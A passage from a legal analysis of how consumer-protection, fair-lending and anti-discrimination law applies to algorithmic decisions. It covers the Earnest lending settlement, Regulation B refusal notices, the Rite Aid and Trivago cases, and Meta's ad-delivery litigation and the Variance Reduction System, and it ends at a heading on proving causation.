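Massachusetts would now find it harder to use the federal Act for the first two rows, because the CFPB no longer accepts that the Act covers unequal effects. The last two rows do not depend on that reading of the Act.

### What counted as an AI model

The settlement defines an AI model as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest uses to automate decisions about loans, with machine learning as only one example. The scorecard therefore counts as AI in Massachusetts, although it would probably fall outside the EU's AI Act because people wrote the whole formula.

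The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), accordingly described the case as one about AI. But the only variable the state tied to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants was one a person had chosen and weighted, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a learned proxy. The broad definition still has a practical advantage, because Earnest cannot avoid its new duties by replacing a learned model with a simpler formula.

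Earnest also agreed that no model would use the college default rate or a school's rank as an input. Compliance is easy to check, but a model could learn much the same thing from the college's location. The ban on the green-card rule goes further, because Earnest must also ensure that no model replicates that rule. Suppose the company trained a model on its old refusals after deleting immigration status, and the model learned to refuse people with a short American credit history and a foreign degree. That could breach the agreement even though nobody had written the rule back in. The settlement doesn't define "replicate", so it is unclear whether a model that refused 95% of these applicants would be in breach.

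### What "knew or should have known" adds

Each group of allegations ends with the claim that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and broke the law. The state would not have needed to prove this to establish a violation, but under Chapter 93A, a court can impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation if the business knew or should have known that it was breaking the statute.

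The state alleged that Earnest violated the federal Act each time it used the default rate. If a court accepted this, 500 applications would be enough for a maximum penalty of $2.5 million. The settlement was for the same amount but does not explain how the two sides arrived at it, so this calculation only illustrates how quickly penalties can grow when a company applies one criterion to thousands of people.

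Whether a person wrote a criterion or a model learned it can affect this part of a case. Someone who adds a college's default rate to a scorecard can hardly claim not to know it is there. But a lender using a learned model may really not know which criteria the model applies, and the dispute is then about whether the lender should have checked.

### Failing to test as a violation

The state treated failing to check for discrimination as itself a violation. It alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact, checked the effects of individual inputs, or reviewed its underwriters' decisions for discrimination. Earnest's own policy required its compliance officer to receive written certification that every new lending criterion met the company's fair-lending rules, but the state alleged that the officer never received one.

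This allegation does not require anyone to have been harmed by an untested model. In a disparate-impact case, a lender that never tested its model might still win if the model turned out to treat groups equally. On the state's theory, the same lender would have broken the law by using the model without reasonable precautions. British public bodies already have a similar duty, as the facial recognition case against the police showed, but it does not apply to private lenders.

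The state offered two justifications. The first was that a lender's duty to comply with fair-lending law requires it to take reasonable steps to do so. The second was that Earnest had mentioned its technology in its advertisements, so customers reasonably expected the company to use it lawfully and to have adequate safeguards. This second argument goes too far, because customers expect every business to obey the law, and almost any illegal act by a company that advertises would then also be a deception. The duty to take precautions is a better basis, though a court would still have to decide whether a lack of testing is unfair when nobody can show an injury.

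In *No AI Law?*, Mark Metrey (2025), a lawyer at a firm that advises lenders, writes that the state objected to Earnest's failure to test the college default-rate variable rather than to its use. This narrower account is hard to reconcile with the allegation that Earnest broke the law every time it used the variable, or with the permanent ban on it. A lender that tested the variable, found the disparity and kept using it could still have been liable.

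Earnest must now test its models and its written rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a list of its models with their training data, parameters, dates of use and test results. The list must also show each feature and threshold in its written rules. The company must report to the state annually for three years after an initial review. The settlement ends only the attorney general's civil claims over this conduct, so borrowers and other government agencies can still sue.

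### Telling people why they were refused

A refused borrower can't challenge a criterion she doesn't know about. Federal law partly addresses this by requiring a lender to tell her its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give its specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A lender can't satisfy Regulation B by saying only that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that it followed its internal standards.

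The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, explains what the lender must disclose for each type of decision. If a scoring system refused her, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and if an employee refused her, factors the employee actually considered. If a written rule refused her automatically, the lender must name the specific factor that triggered it. If her score was borderline and an employee then refused her, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the employee's review.

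For a scoring system, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose the woman with 587 points needed 600 to pass and had these results.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
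|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 240 | 228 | None | 245 | 5 |
| Debts | 215 | 205 | None | 212 | None |
| Credit history | 157 | 177 | 20 | 165 | 8 |
| School | −25 | −8 | 17 | −5 | 20 |
| Total | 587 | 602 | | 617 | |

Her credit history is the main reason under the first method, and her school is under the second. Both methods are lawful, and the school comes near the top of either list, so she should learn that it counted against her. The lender can't leave it out just because it would look odd or embarrassing. The commentary gives the example of "age of automobile", which a lender must disclose if the system scored it, even if the applicant can't see what her car has to do with her credit.

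But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. A notice that lists "school attended" gives her the criterion but doesn't show that it stands in for race. She would need data about other applicants to find that out.

Massachusetts alleged that Earnest broke these rules in two ways. Employees who refused an application by hand had to choose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu written into the company's database. At various times the menu left out educational factors, including the college default rate, although the scoring models used them. An employee whose real reason was missing picked another one. An applicant refused because of her college might have received a letter giving a different reason and spent months fixing the wrong problem.

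Regulation B addresses almost exactly this mistake. Its instructions for sample forms, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, rule out "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". Even a fully transparent scoring model would not have fixed Earnest's menu.

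The other alleged breach involved a model that Earnest used to generate reasons for refusals. When it failed to produce a specific reason, an employee had to work out why the application had been refused without being able to see how the scoring model had reached its result. The settlement requires Earnest to have methods for ensuring that its credit models are interpretable and for checking the accuracy of every reason on every notice.

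That is much harder with a learned model than with the table above. A model that scores income and credit history together may have no separate points for either. The lender can change one input at a time and see how the score changes, but the result may depend on which values the lender substitutes and in what order.

### The federal rules on reasons today

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that using a complicated algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons when they deny credit. In a second circular in 2023, it warned them against relying on the reasons printed on sample forms. The agency withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page.

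The duty remains after the agency withdrew its explanation, because it is in the statute and the regulation. The agency's summary of its April 2026 amendments, on the page for CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lists no change to the notice requirement. The National Consumer Law Center has advised lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court (NCLC (2025) counts 67). A separate rule in May 2026 ended a requirement that lenders tell the government why they refused credit to small businesses. Small businesses keep their right to an explanation, but regulators will have less data for spotting patterns in refusals.

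The wider changes to the credit rules are still in dispute. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The plaintiffs want the court to stop the agency from abandoning liability for unequal effects, among other changes.

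Federal regulators also differ more than the CFPB's position suggests. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending. It also reported that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was then giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI.

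Colorado's new law on automated decisions will also require banks to show rejected borrowers the data the banks' AI used and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### Rite Aid and the unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, applied the unfairness test to a learned system in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The company had installed facial recognition cameras in some shops to catch people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that thousands of the matches were wrong and that staff followed, searched or threw out innocent customers, including an 11-year-old girl whom they stopped and searched.

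The system depended on all three kinds of criterion. A learned model compared each customer's face with photographs on a watchlist and produced a confidence score for each match. The score needed to trigger an alert was a setting, which Rite Aid chose in consultation with its vendors. The alert came with a written instruction, most often to approach the person, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. Employees generally did not see the score, so they couldn't tell a strong match from a weak one.

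Even a very small error rate can make most of such a system's alerts wrong. Suppose the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10 million comparisons. A shop with 1,000 visitors a day and a watchlist of 20,000 faces makes 20 million comparisons a day, so it should expect two false alerts daily. If someone who really is on the list comes in once every ten days, about 20 of every 21 alerts will be wrong. Doubling the watchlist doubles the false alerts, yet Rite Aid allegedly trained its security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

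The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had plenty of warning. A photograph added in the Bronx produced more than 1,000 alerts within about two and a half months, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. One vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid did not ask either vendor for evidence of accuracy, did not measure false alerts during its trial of the system, and kept using blurry photographs that broke its own rules. Its staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts over one eight-month period. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed media and customer reactions as the only risk.

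These facts fit the elements of unfairness closely. A false accusation or an unfilled prescription is a substantial injury. Customers couldn't reasonably avoid these injuries, because Rite Aid didn't tell them about the cameras and instructed employees not to reveal the cameras. Catching shoplifters is a benefit, but the company kept too few records to show how often the system caught any.

The FTC also alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and female customers were especially likely to be harmed. About 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in areas where they were not. In one incident, employees called the police on a Black woman whom the software had matched with a photograph of "a white lady with blonde hair". The alleged disparities made the injury more serious, but the FTC's case did not depend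 on them.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations about facial recognition. The Record's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using AI facial recognition following abuses* reported that the proposed settlement banned the company from using the technology for five years. Like the Earnest settlement, this one left open whether a court would have found the missing precautions unlawful. The FTC filed its complaint against Rite Aid, not the vendors that supplied the system. A disclaimer may protect a vendor from its customer's claims, but it also gives the customer another reason to test the system.

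### Trivago and the deception test

Australia's consumer regulator did take its case, against Trivago, to trial. Trivago's website compares hotel prices from different booking sites. For each hotel, it displayed one offer in large green type, a few others beside it in smaller type, and the rest behind a button. The company's television advertisements told viewers they could find their ideal hotel "for the best price".

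In the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), expert witnesses for both sides agreed that Trivago had highlighted an offer over a cheaper one in about 66% of listings. Booking sites paid Trivago for each click on their offers, and a site that paid more had a better chance of the top position. Trivago scored each offer with a formula that took account of its price, the payment per click and the revenue Trivago expected from showing it. The expected revenue was the predicted chance of a click multiplied by an adjusted payment.

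The experts disagreed about which factor mattered most. The regulator's expert trained a model to predict which offer would win and found that the payment had a relative importance of 53% to 59% and the price about 1%. Trivago's expert analysed the formula itself and put the price at 46% to 60% and the payment at 34% to 45%.

Both results can come from one formula. Suppose an offer's score is 300 minus its price plus twice the payment, all in Australian dollars.

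| Offer | Price | Payment per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A$200 | A$1 | 102 |
| B | A$203 | A$3 | 103 |
| C | A$260 | A$4 | 48 |

Price explains nearly all of the difference between C and the others, but C had no chance of winning. B beats A only because B's booking site paid more. Trivago's expert accepted that payments acted as a tiebreaker between similarly cheap offers. The regulator's expert compared the question to a sprint, in which the factors that explain all the runners' times may not explain who wins.

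Trivago's best hope was therefore to show that its highlighted offers were better in some other way. It pointed to a score for the quality of each booking site's web page, but it called none of its own staff as witnesses, and the judge refused to assume that the score worked as Trivago described. Even if it did, it would have measured the web page rather than the hotel deal, and a booking site's higher payment to Trivago does not benefit the traveller.

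The judge found that Trivago had represented the highlighted offer as the cheapest or as better in some other respect, and that this was misleading. According to the company's own figures, over about thirteen months users clicked on the highlighted offer in 20 million sessions, but on an offer from the hidden list in only 1.4 million. The judge also found that Trivago had exaggerated savings by comparing the highlighted price with the price of a more expensive type of room.

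Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020 (ACCC, *Trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*), and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million. The findings of liability against Trivago are final, unlike the allegations against Earnest and Rite Aid.

Trivago broke the law because its ranking did not match what its advertising and display led people to believe. Liability did not require proof that Trivago meant to mislead anyone. The formula may have worked exactly as its designers intended, and ranking offers by payment would have been lawful if the site had clearly told users.

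### When the origin of a criterion still matters

Neither test usually depends on how a criterion got into the software. If Rite Aid wrongly throws out a customer, her injury is the same whether a guard misread a handwritten list or a model misidentified her face. Trivago's promise of the best price would have been just as misleading if the company had instead trained a model to maximise its revenue and the model had learned to favour booking sites that paid more.

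Retraining a model can make a business's true claims about its software false. Suppose a lender truthfully advertises that where people studied does not affect its decisions. A year later it retrains its model with applicants' full CVs, and the model starts to penalise applicants from certain colleges. The advertisement is now false, and the lender may not know. It could still be liable for deception, since the test depends on what customers would reasonably believe.

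Whether a rule was written or learned matters more when a regulator accuses a company of failing to take precautions. A company can be expected to guard only against harm it could have foreseen. The effect of a green-card rule is obvious from reading it. A learned model's errors may become visible only through testing, so a regulator has to show that a reasonable company would have tested. This was easy to argue against Rite Aid, whose employees were already complaining about false alerts, but it would be harder against a company whose model had shown no sign of trouble.

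Whether discrimination alone can be an unfair practice is also unsettled. Supporters argue that being refused a loan because of race can be a substantial injury that the applicant cannot avoid. Opponents argue that Congress wrote separate discrimination statutes, with their own protected traits and defences, and that a general ban on unfairness would let regulators get around those statutes' limits. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas accepted a similar argument and set aside a CFPB examination manual that treated discrimination as unfair. The FTC's case against Rite Aid did not depend on this question, because a false accusation of shoplifting injures a customer of any race.

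## Advertising systems that combine chosen audiences with learned delivery

Someone who never sees an advertisement for a job or a flat doesn't know she has missed anything, whereas a refused applicant knows she was turned down. On a large platform, the advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software then picks who in that audience sees the advertisement. In the United States, anyone who sues the platform also has to overcome a 1996 statute that protects websites from liability for what other people post on them.

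### Required questions and an open comment box

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The website loses this protection if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information.

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people looking for one. New users had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and use drop-down menus to say what they would accept in a roommate. The site used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. A gay man, for example, got no emails about rooms whose owners had excluded gay men. The form ended with a blank box for additional comments, where some users wrote that they wanted a white roommate.

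Two California fair-housing groups sued Roommates.com, and in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit considered the site's immunity separately for each feature. Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, writing for eight of the eleven judges, held that the site was not immune for its questions, because it had written them, or for its search and email systems, because it had designed them to hide listings based on answers it required users to give. The site was immune for the comment box, where users decided for themselves what to write.

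The majority asked whether a website "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". A website that only provides "neutral tools" keeps its immunity, even if someone uses them unlawfully. Kozinski's example was a person typing "white roommate" into an ordinary search engine. A housing site that lets users write their own email filters would also be immune, as long as it didn't require discriminatory criteria. So a tool can be neutral in this sense and still produce very unequal results.

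Judge Margaret McKeown, writing for the three dissenters, agreed about the questions but thought Congress had meant to protect the sorting and searching of users' information. She also thought the majority had exposed every site with drop-down menus to lawsuits.

Roommates.com lost its immunity but eventually won the case, because the Ninth Circuit held in 2012 that the housing statutes do not cover a person's choice of whom to share a home with.

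### How an advertisement reaches someone

People wrote every criterion on Roommates.com. Facebook's advertising system uses learned models as well as menus, and it processes an advertisement in four steps.

1. The advertiser supplies the text, the picture and a budget, and chooses an objective, such as views, clicks or sales.
2. It chooses an audience from the platform's menus, by location or interests for example, or uploads a list of its own customers.
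3. It can ask the platform to expand that list. Facebook's "lookalike" tool finds what the listed people have in common and builds a larger audience of people who resemble them.
4. Whenever someone in the audience is about to see an advertisement, the platform runs an auction among all the advertisers who want to reach that person.

The highest bid doesn't necessarily win the auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula used by Meta, Facebook's parent company:

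total value = bid × predicted chance that the person responds + quality score

Suppose a garage wants clicks on an advertisement for a mechanic's job and is willing to show it to any adult. It bids $2 per click, and the advertisement's quality score is worth 1 cent.

| Viewer | Predicted chance of a click | Garage's total value | Best rival's total value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 2% | 5 cents | 4 cents | He sees the job |
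| A woman, whom the model thinks less likely to click | 1% | 3 cents | 4 cents | She doesn't |
| A woman just as likely to click, whom rivals will pay more to reach | 2% | 5 cents | 6 cents | She doesn't |

The garage asked for clicks and did not ask the system to favor men. The first woman misses the job because of a learned prediction, and the second because of competition from other advertisers. Lambrecht and Tucker found the effect of competition in advertisements for careers in science and technology, according to *Into the Unknown* (2026). The advertisements were meant to be gender-neutral, but more men than women saw them because women cost more to reach.

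The garage would not learn any of this from its account. Advertisers usually set a budget and let Meta bid for them, and Meta does not report the individual bids.

### An experiment with neutral audiences

Early concern about Facebook focused on the menus advertisers used to choose their audiences. In 2016, ProPublica reporters bought housing advertisements that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". When the federal housing department accused Facebook of discrimination in March 2019, it also blamed the delivery system, and Facebook replied that the department had "no evidence" for that claim.

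Less than a week later, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) supplied evidence in *Discrimination through optimization*. They spent just over $8,500 on Facebook advertisements. To test the effect of content, they ran several advertisements at the same time with the same audience and budget, so that all faced the same competition. If Facebook ignored content, each advertisement should have reached a similar mix of people.

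Facebook reports the sex of the people an advertisement reaches but not their race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which include race. They uploaded lists of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, then inferred race from the regions in Facebook's delivery reports. They ran each housing advertisement a second time with the regions swapped, in case people in one area cared more about cheap houses.

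Changing only the budget changed the share of men in the audience. At $1 a day, more than 55% of the people reached were men, and at the highest budgets fewer than 45% were. The advertisement's content had a much larger effect. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience that was over 75% men, while one about cosmetics reached an audience that was over 90% women. The pictures caused most of this difference.

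The researchers then made the pictures 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but the image data stayed in the file. When the ads targeted all American adults, the audience for the invisible "male" pictures was still nearly 60% men, compared with about 45% for the invisible "female" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the images and predicting who would like them.

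Facebook also delivered realistic job advertisements to audiences that differed by gender and race. The audiences for lumberjack advertisements were over 90% men and over 70% white, and those for janitor advertisements were over 65% women and over 75% Black. The audiences for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black.

Ali and colleagues don't claim that these figures describe job or housing advertisements in general. They had also asked Facebook to find people who would click, and an employer might say that men are more interested in lumberjack jobs. In 2021 Korolova and two other researchers addressed this by pairing jobs that the same people were qualified for, such as delivery driving for Domino's, whose drivers are mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are mostly women. Facebook still showed the Instacart job to a larger share of women. LinkedIn's delivery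 did not show this skew.

*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) extended the method to college ads and found racial skew there too. *Into the Unknown* found that, in some contexts, Google showed a real campaign for small-business owners disproportionately to users it had classified as male.

### What the government settled with Meta

On June 21, 2022, the United States sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act and filed a settlement the same day. Meta denied liability in the settlement agreement (Justice Department, 2022). A judge approved the settlement on June 27 and entered it as a final judgment, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The allegations covered three parts of Meta's advertising system.

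| Part of the system | Allegation | What Meta agreed to do |
|---|---|---|
| Menus | They let advertisers include or exclude people by protected trait, and Meta encouraged this | Limit the targeting options for housing |
| "Special Ad Audience", a later version of the lookalike tool | Its algorithm used protected traits to decide who resembled the advertiser's list | Stop offering it for housing |
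| Delivery | The algorithms relied partly on protected traits, and skewed the audience even when the advertiser's choices were neutral | Build a system to reduce the skew |

The government alleged that Meta engaged in disparate treatment by deliberately classifying users by protected trait and designing algorithms that relied on those traits. The Justice Department announced at the time that it was also alleging disparate impact. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the statute allowed.

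Meta had already tried to fix the lookalike tool after a 2019 settlement with housing groups. It removed traits such as age and sex from the tool's inputs for housing, job and credit advertisements and gave it the new name. An outside audit found that the resulting audiences were still skewed, as one would expect if other inputs were acting as proxies.

For delivery, Meta and the government chose to regulate the result. The Variance Reduction System starts with everyone the advertiser's choices allow and counts how many advertisements of any kind each group saw in the past 30 days. Suppose 55% of those views went to women. If women account for only 35% of the views of the garage's advertisement, the variance is

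½ × (|0.55 − 0.35| + |0.45 − 0.65|) = 0.20

so a fifth of the views would have to move from men to women to match the baseline. Meta makes the same calculation for race, which it estimates from surnames and postcodes. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta later applied the system to job and credit advertisements voluntarily.

When the variance is too high, the system changes the advertiser's bid. Raising the garage's bid from $2.00 to $3.20 for the first woman in the earlier table would bring its total value to 4.2 cents, enough to beat the rival. Cutting the bid to $1.40 for the man would reduce its total value to 3.8 cents, and he would no longer see the job. Either change would reduce the variance, but the second would not show the job to any more women.

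The part of the system that chooses between these changes receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance figure, but not anyone's race or sex. It has learned from past data which change is likely to help. Meta is therefore correcting one set of learned proxies with another, which works only because the summary contains information about race and sex.

The agreement required 91.7% of housing advertisements with at least 1,000 views to have a variance from the baseline of no more than 10% by sex, and 81% to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, an outside reviewer that Meta paid with the government's consent, checked the calculations using data that Meta supplied.

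Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advertisement with and without it, 36 times. In all 18 tests on race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The method probably makes Meta's results look somewhat better than they were, because the researchers couldn't see the true baseline. They estimated it by averaging the advertisements that had gone through the system, which were bound to be close to their own average.

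The other findings don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, an advertisement reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost about 12% more per person reached. Both groups saw less of a hair-product advertisement in four of six tests. The voluntary version, used for employment and credit, also looked weaker. Without the system, 60% to 65% of the hair-product advertisement's viewers were Black. That share fell to about 43% when the researchers labelled the advertisement as housing, but only to between 55% and 60% when they labelled it as employment or credit.

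The targets also had gaps. They counted views, not people, so showing a job advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal if the baseline were half and half. They also gave every advertisement the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for nearly 79% of all views. If housing advertisements are similar, Meta could have met the 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected, though the researchers did not show that it had. The researchers tested splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

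Once the two sides had agreed on the targets, the Justice Department told the judge that the settlement would run until June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, Meta's duties to meet the targets and submit to review ended on that date. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its advertisements, but the federal government has turned against disparate-impact claims. A new federal case about delivery would probably have to show that Meta intentionally used a protected trait.

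### When a delivery model's choices count as intentional

A California court has allowed a claim of this kind to go forward. Samantha Liapes, who was 48 and had no life insurance, alleged that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. One ad went only to people aged 25 to 45, and another only to men aged 30 to 64. She sued under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, a state law that bans discrimination by businesses but requires proof of intent except in disability cases. The trial judge dismissed her case, reasoning that Facebook's tools were neutral and merely had unequal effects.

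The California Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The court had to assume that the plaintiff's allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Facebook had discriminated. It noted that Facebook's menus required advertisers to select an age range and gender, and that Facebook had advised those with mostly female customers to consider excluding men. The default was all adults of any gender, but Facebook encouraged advertisers to narrow it.

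The claim about delivery is more novel. Liapes alleged that the delivery algorithm gave age and gender more weight than other data, even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone. The California Court of Appeal held that this amounted to alleging intentional discrimination because the tools "expressly rely" on those traits. Facebook's aim of getting more clicks was no defence, since a profit motive does not excuse discrimination.

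This reasoning resembles the pension case, where accurate statistics about women's longer lives did not excuse the employer's use of sex. But the pension administrators knew they were charging women more, while Facebook's engineers may have included gender as an input without knowing how much weight it would get for insurance ads. The court still treated the alleged use of gender as intentional. The same argument would be much weaker if Facebook had removed age and gender and the model had then reconstructed them from other data.

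The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, argued in a brief opposing the ruling that some correlation between ad delivery and protected traits is inevitable across so many auctions, and that the decision came close to liability without fault. This overstates the ruling, because Liapes had alleged more than a correlation. The Center's objection that the court would allow such correlations as evidence of intent is stronger, since competition alone produces one in the garage example.

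The court also let Liapes argue that Facebook had aided discrimination by the insurers. In *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023), law professor Eric Goldman criticised the court for ignoring *Twitter v. Taamneh*, a recent Supreme Court decision on aiding and abetting. The Supreme Court held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack by recommending the Islamic State's posts in the same way as other content. The omission is surprising, but Liapes had a possible answer to *Taamneh*, because she alleged that Facebook had urged advertisers to exclude people by sex.

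In October 2025 another California appeal court rejected the reverse argument, that an advertiser was liable for helping Facebook discriminate. A Facebook user had sued Woodbury University over advertisements he did not receive. He alleged that Facebook's algorithm discriminates regardless of which audience an advertiser selects, and the court reasoned that, if so, the university's selection had not helped Facebook discriminate (Goldman (2025), in *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads*). On that reasoning, the garage would not have aided Facebook's discrimination just by buying an advertisement.

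### Immunity for learned recommendations

Facebook also claimed immunity from Liapes's suit, arguing that its tools were neutral and that the insurers had created the advertisements. The California court rejected this argument and compared Facebook with Roommates.com, since both had required users to disclose protected traits and then allegedly used those traits to decide what people could see. The Ninth Circuit had reached a similar preliminary conclusion about housing advertisements in *Vargas v. Facebook* in June 2023. The law firm Pillsbury warned that *Vargas* made the scope of immunity less clear and could discourage new uses of algorithms.

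Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether Section 230 protects learned recommendations in cases that don't involve discrimination. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl died after trying to copy a "blackout challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting alleged that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that arranging and distributing other people's posts is part of publishing, so Meta was immune.

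Under the second approach, Meta could argue that choosing who sees the garage's advertisement is also just distribution. A woman who was not shown the advertisement would have a better reply than the plaintiff in *M.P.* had. The advertisement is lawful and welcomes everyone, so the only allegedly unlawful element is the selection of viewers, which Meta's software supplied. Roommates.com lost its immunity for a similar reason, although its criterion came from a person rather than a model.

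### The Dutch and French decisions on job advertisements

Two European equality bodies considered what Meta should have done about an audience that was skewed by gender, though no advertiser had requested it. Their decisions followed experiments by the campaign group Global Witness, which bought advertisements for real jobs in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, about 91% of the people who saw ads for jobs such as mechanic were men, and about 79% of those who saw ads for jobs such as preschool teacher were women.

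On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish company, which runs its European advertising, had indirectly discriminated by sex. The figures created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that gender could be an input to the algorithm but did not show that the algorithm wasn't reinforcing stereotypes. The institute reasoned that an algorithm that learns from clicks can pick up stereotyped patterns, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its own (Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*).

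In France, the Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, reached the same conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that Facebook's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and called this indirect discrimination (translation from HRD's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*). It gave Meta three months to act, but Meta rejected the ruling (Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025)). Neither body is a court, and neither can force Meta to comply.

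The French wording is odd, because treating people differently "because of" their gender sounds more like direct discrimination. If gender was an input and raised or lowered a person's chance of seeing a job, there is a good argument that the discrimination was direct. Calling it indirect meant that neither body had to establish how the model used gender. It also let Meta argue that the practice was justified.

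Similar facts therefore received different legal labels. Because California's statute requires intent, Liapes had to allege that the algorithm expressly used age and gender, while the Dutch institute could rely on the results and Meta's failure to explain them. Both approaches hold Meta responsible, since it chose what the model would predict, supplied its data and was the only party able to adjust it. The Dutch approach is easier for claimants, who can buy test advertisements but can't inspect the model.

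### A target somebody chose and means that nobody did

None of these cases required proof that anyone at Meta wanted to keep women from becoming mechanics. People at the company chose to have the model predict responses to ads, and the garage asked for clicks. Both choices were lawful, but the model learned that showing the mechanic's job to men was a good way to get responses.

If Meta removed gender from the model's inputs and the model learned to use the pages people follow instead, 91% of viewers might still be men. The reasoning in *Liapes* would then no longer clearly apply, because the model would not expressly use gender. The Dutch reasoning would still apply, because it depended on the results and on Meta's failure to monitor them. An American woman could bring a disparate-impact claim if the relevant statute allowed one and covered the platform. Otherwise she would need evidence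 of intent, such as a decision by Meta to keep the skew because showing jobs mainly to men was profitable.

The Variance Reduction System was a compromise between leaving Meta's learned delivery method alone and banning click prediction as its target. Meta could still predict clicks, but it also had to keep the audience that saw an ad close to a baseline. A company can meet this second target without knowing which inputs caused the skew. But its engineers must choose the second target as carefully as the first, because a system designed to equalise views may do so by showing a job ad to fewer men.

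## Proving which part of the system caused the result

The researchers who studied Facebook could buy their own advertisements and read the platform's reports on who had seen them. A rejected job applicant has only the refusal and perhaps the time it arrived. To show whether a written rule, a setting or a learned weight caused the refusal, she needs records held by others, usually spread across more than one company.

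### Who holds the records

| Evidence | What it can establish | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and its change history | Whether a written rule exists, when it ran and who added it | The vendor, or the customer if it wrote the rule |
| Configuration log | Which settings were on for a given application, and who changed them | The customer, though the log often sits on the vendor's servers |
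| Archived model versions | What the model would have done with an application on a given date | The vendor |
| Training data and training target | Where a learned weight may have come from | The vendor, unless the model learned from the customer's own records |
| Internal messages | What people knew and wanted | Each company, for its own staff |
| Outcome data | Who applied, who got through, and how that differs by group | The customer, though often nobody has recorded the protected trait |

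Source code can almost settle a dispute about a written rule, but it is nearly useless for a learned weight because the same training code can produce models that have learned different things. An expert therefore needs the trained model itself, in the version that scored the applicant. Vendors retrain their models, and nobody can rerun an old version unless someone kept it. This is partly why the list of models that Earnest agreed to keep is useful.

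Settings also change, because a vendor can add features after an employer has set up the product. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, therefore advises employers to record which AI features they turned on and why. Two of the three Workday features now at issue came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, a year after Mobley sued. HR Dive reported that in August 2025 Workday was preparing a list of the employers that had enabled any of the three, to send to an outside administrator.

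### Four tests

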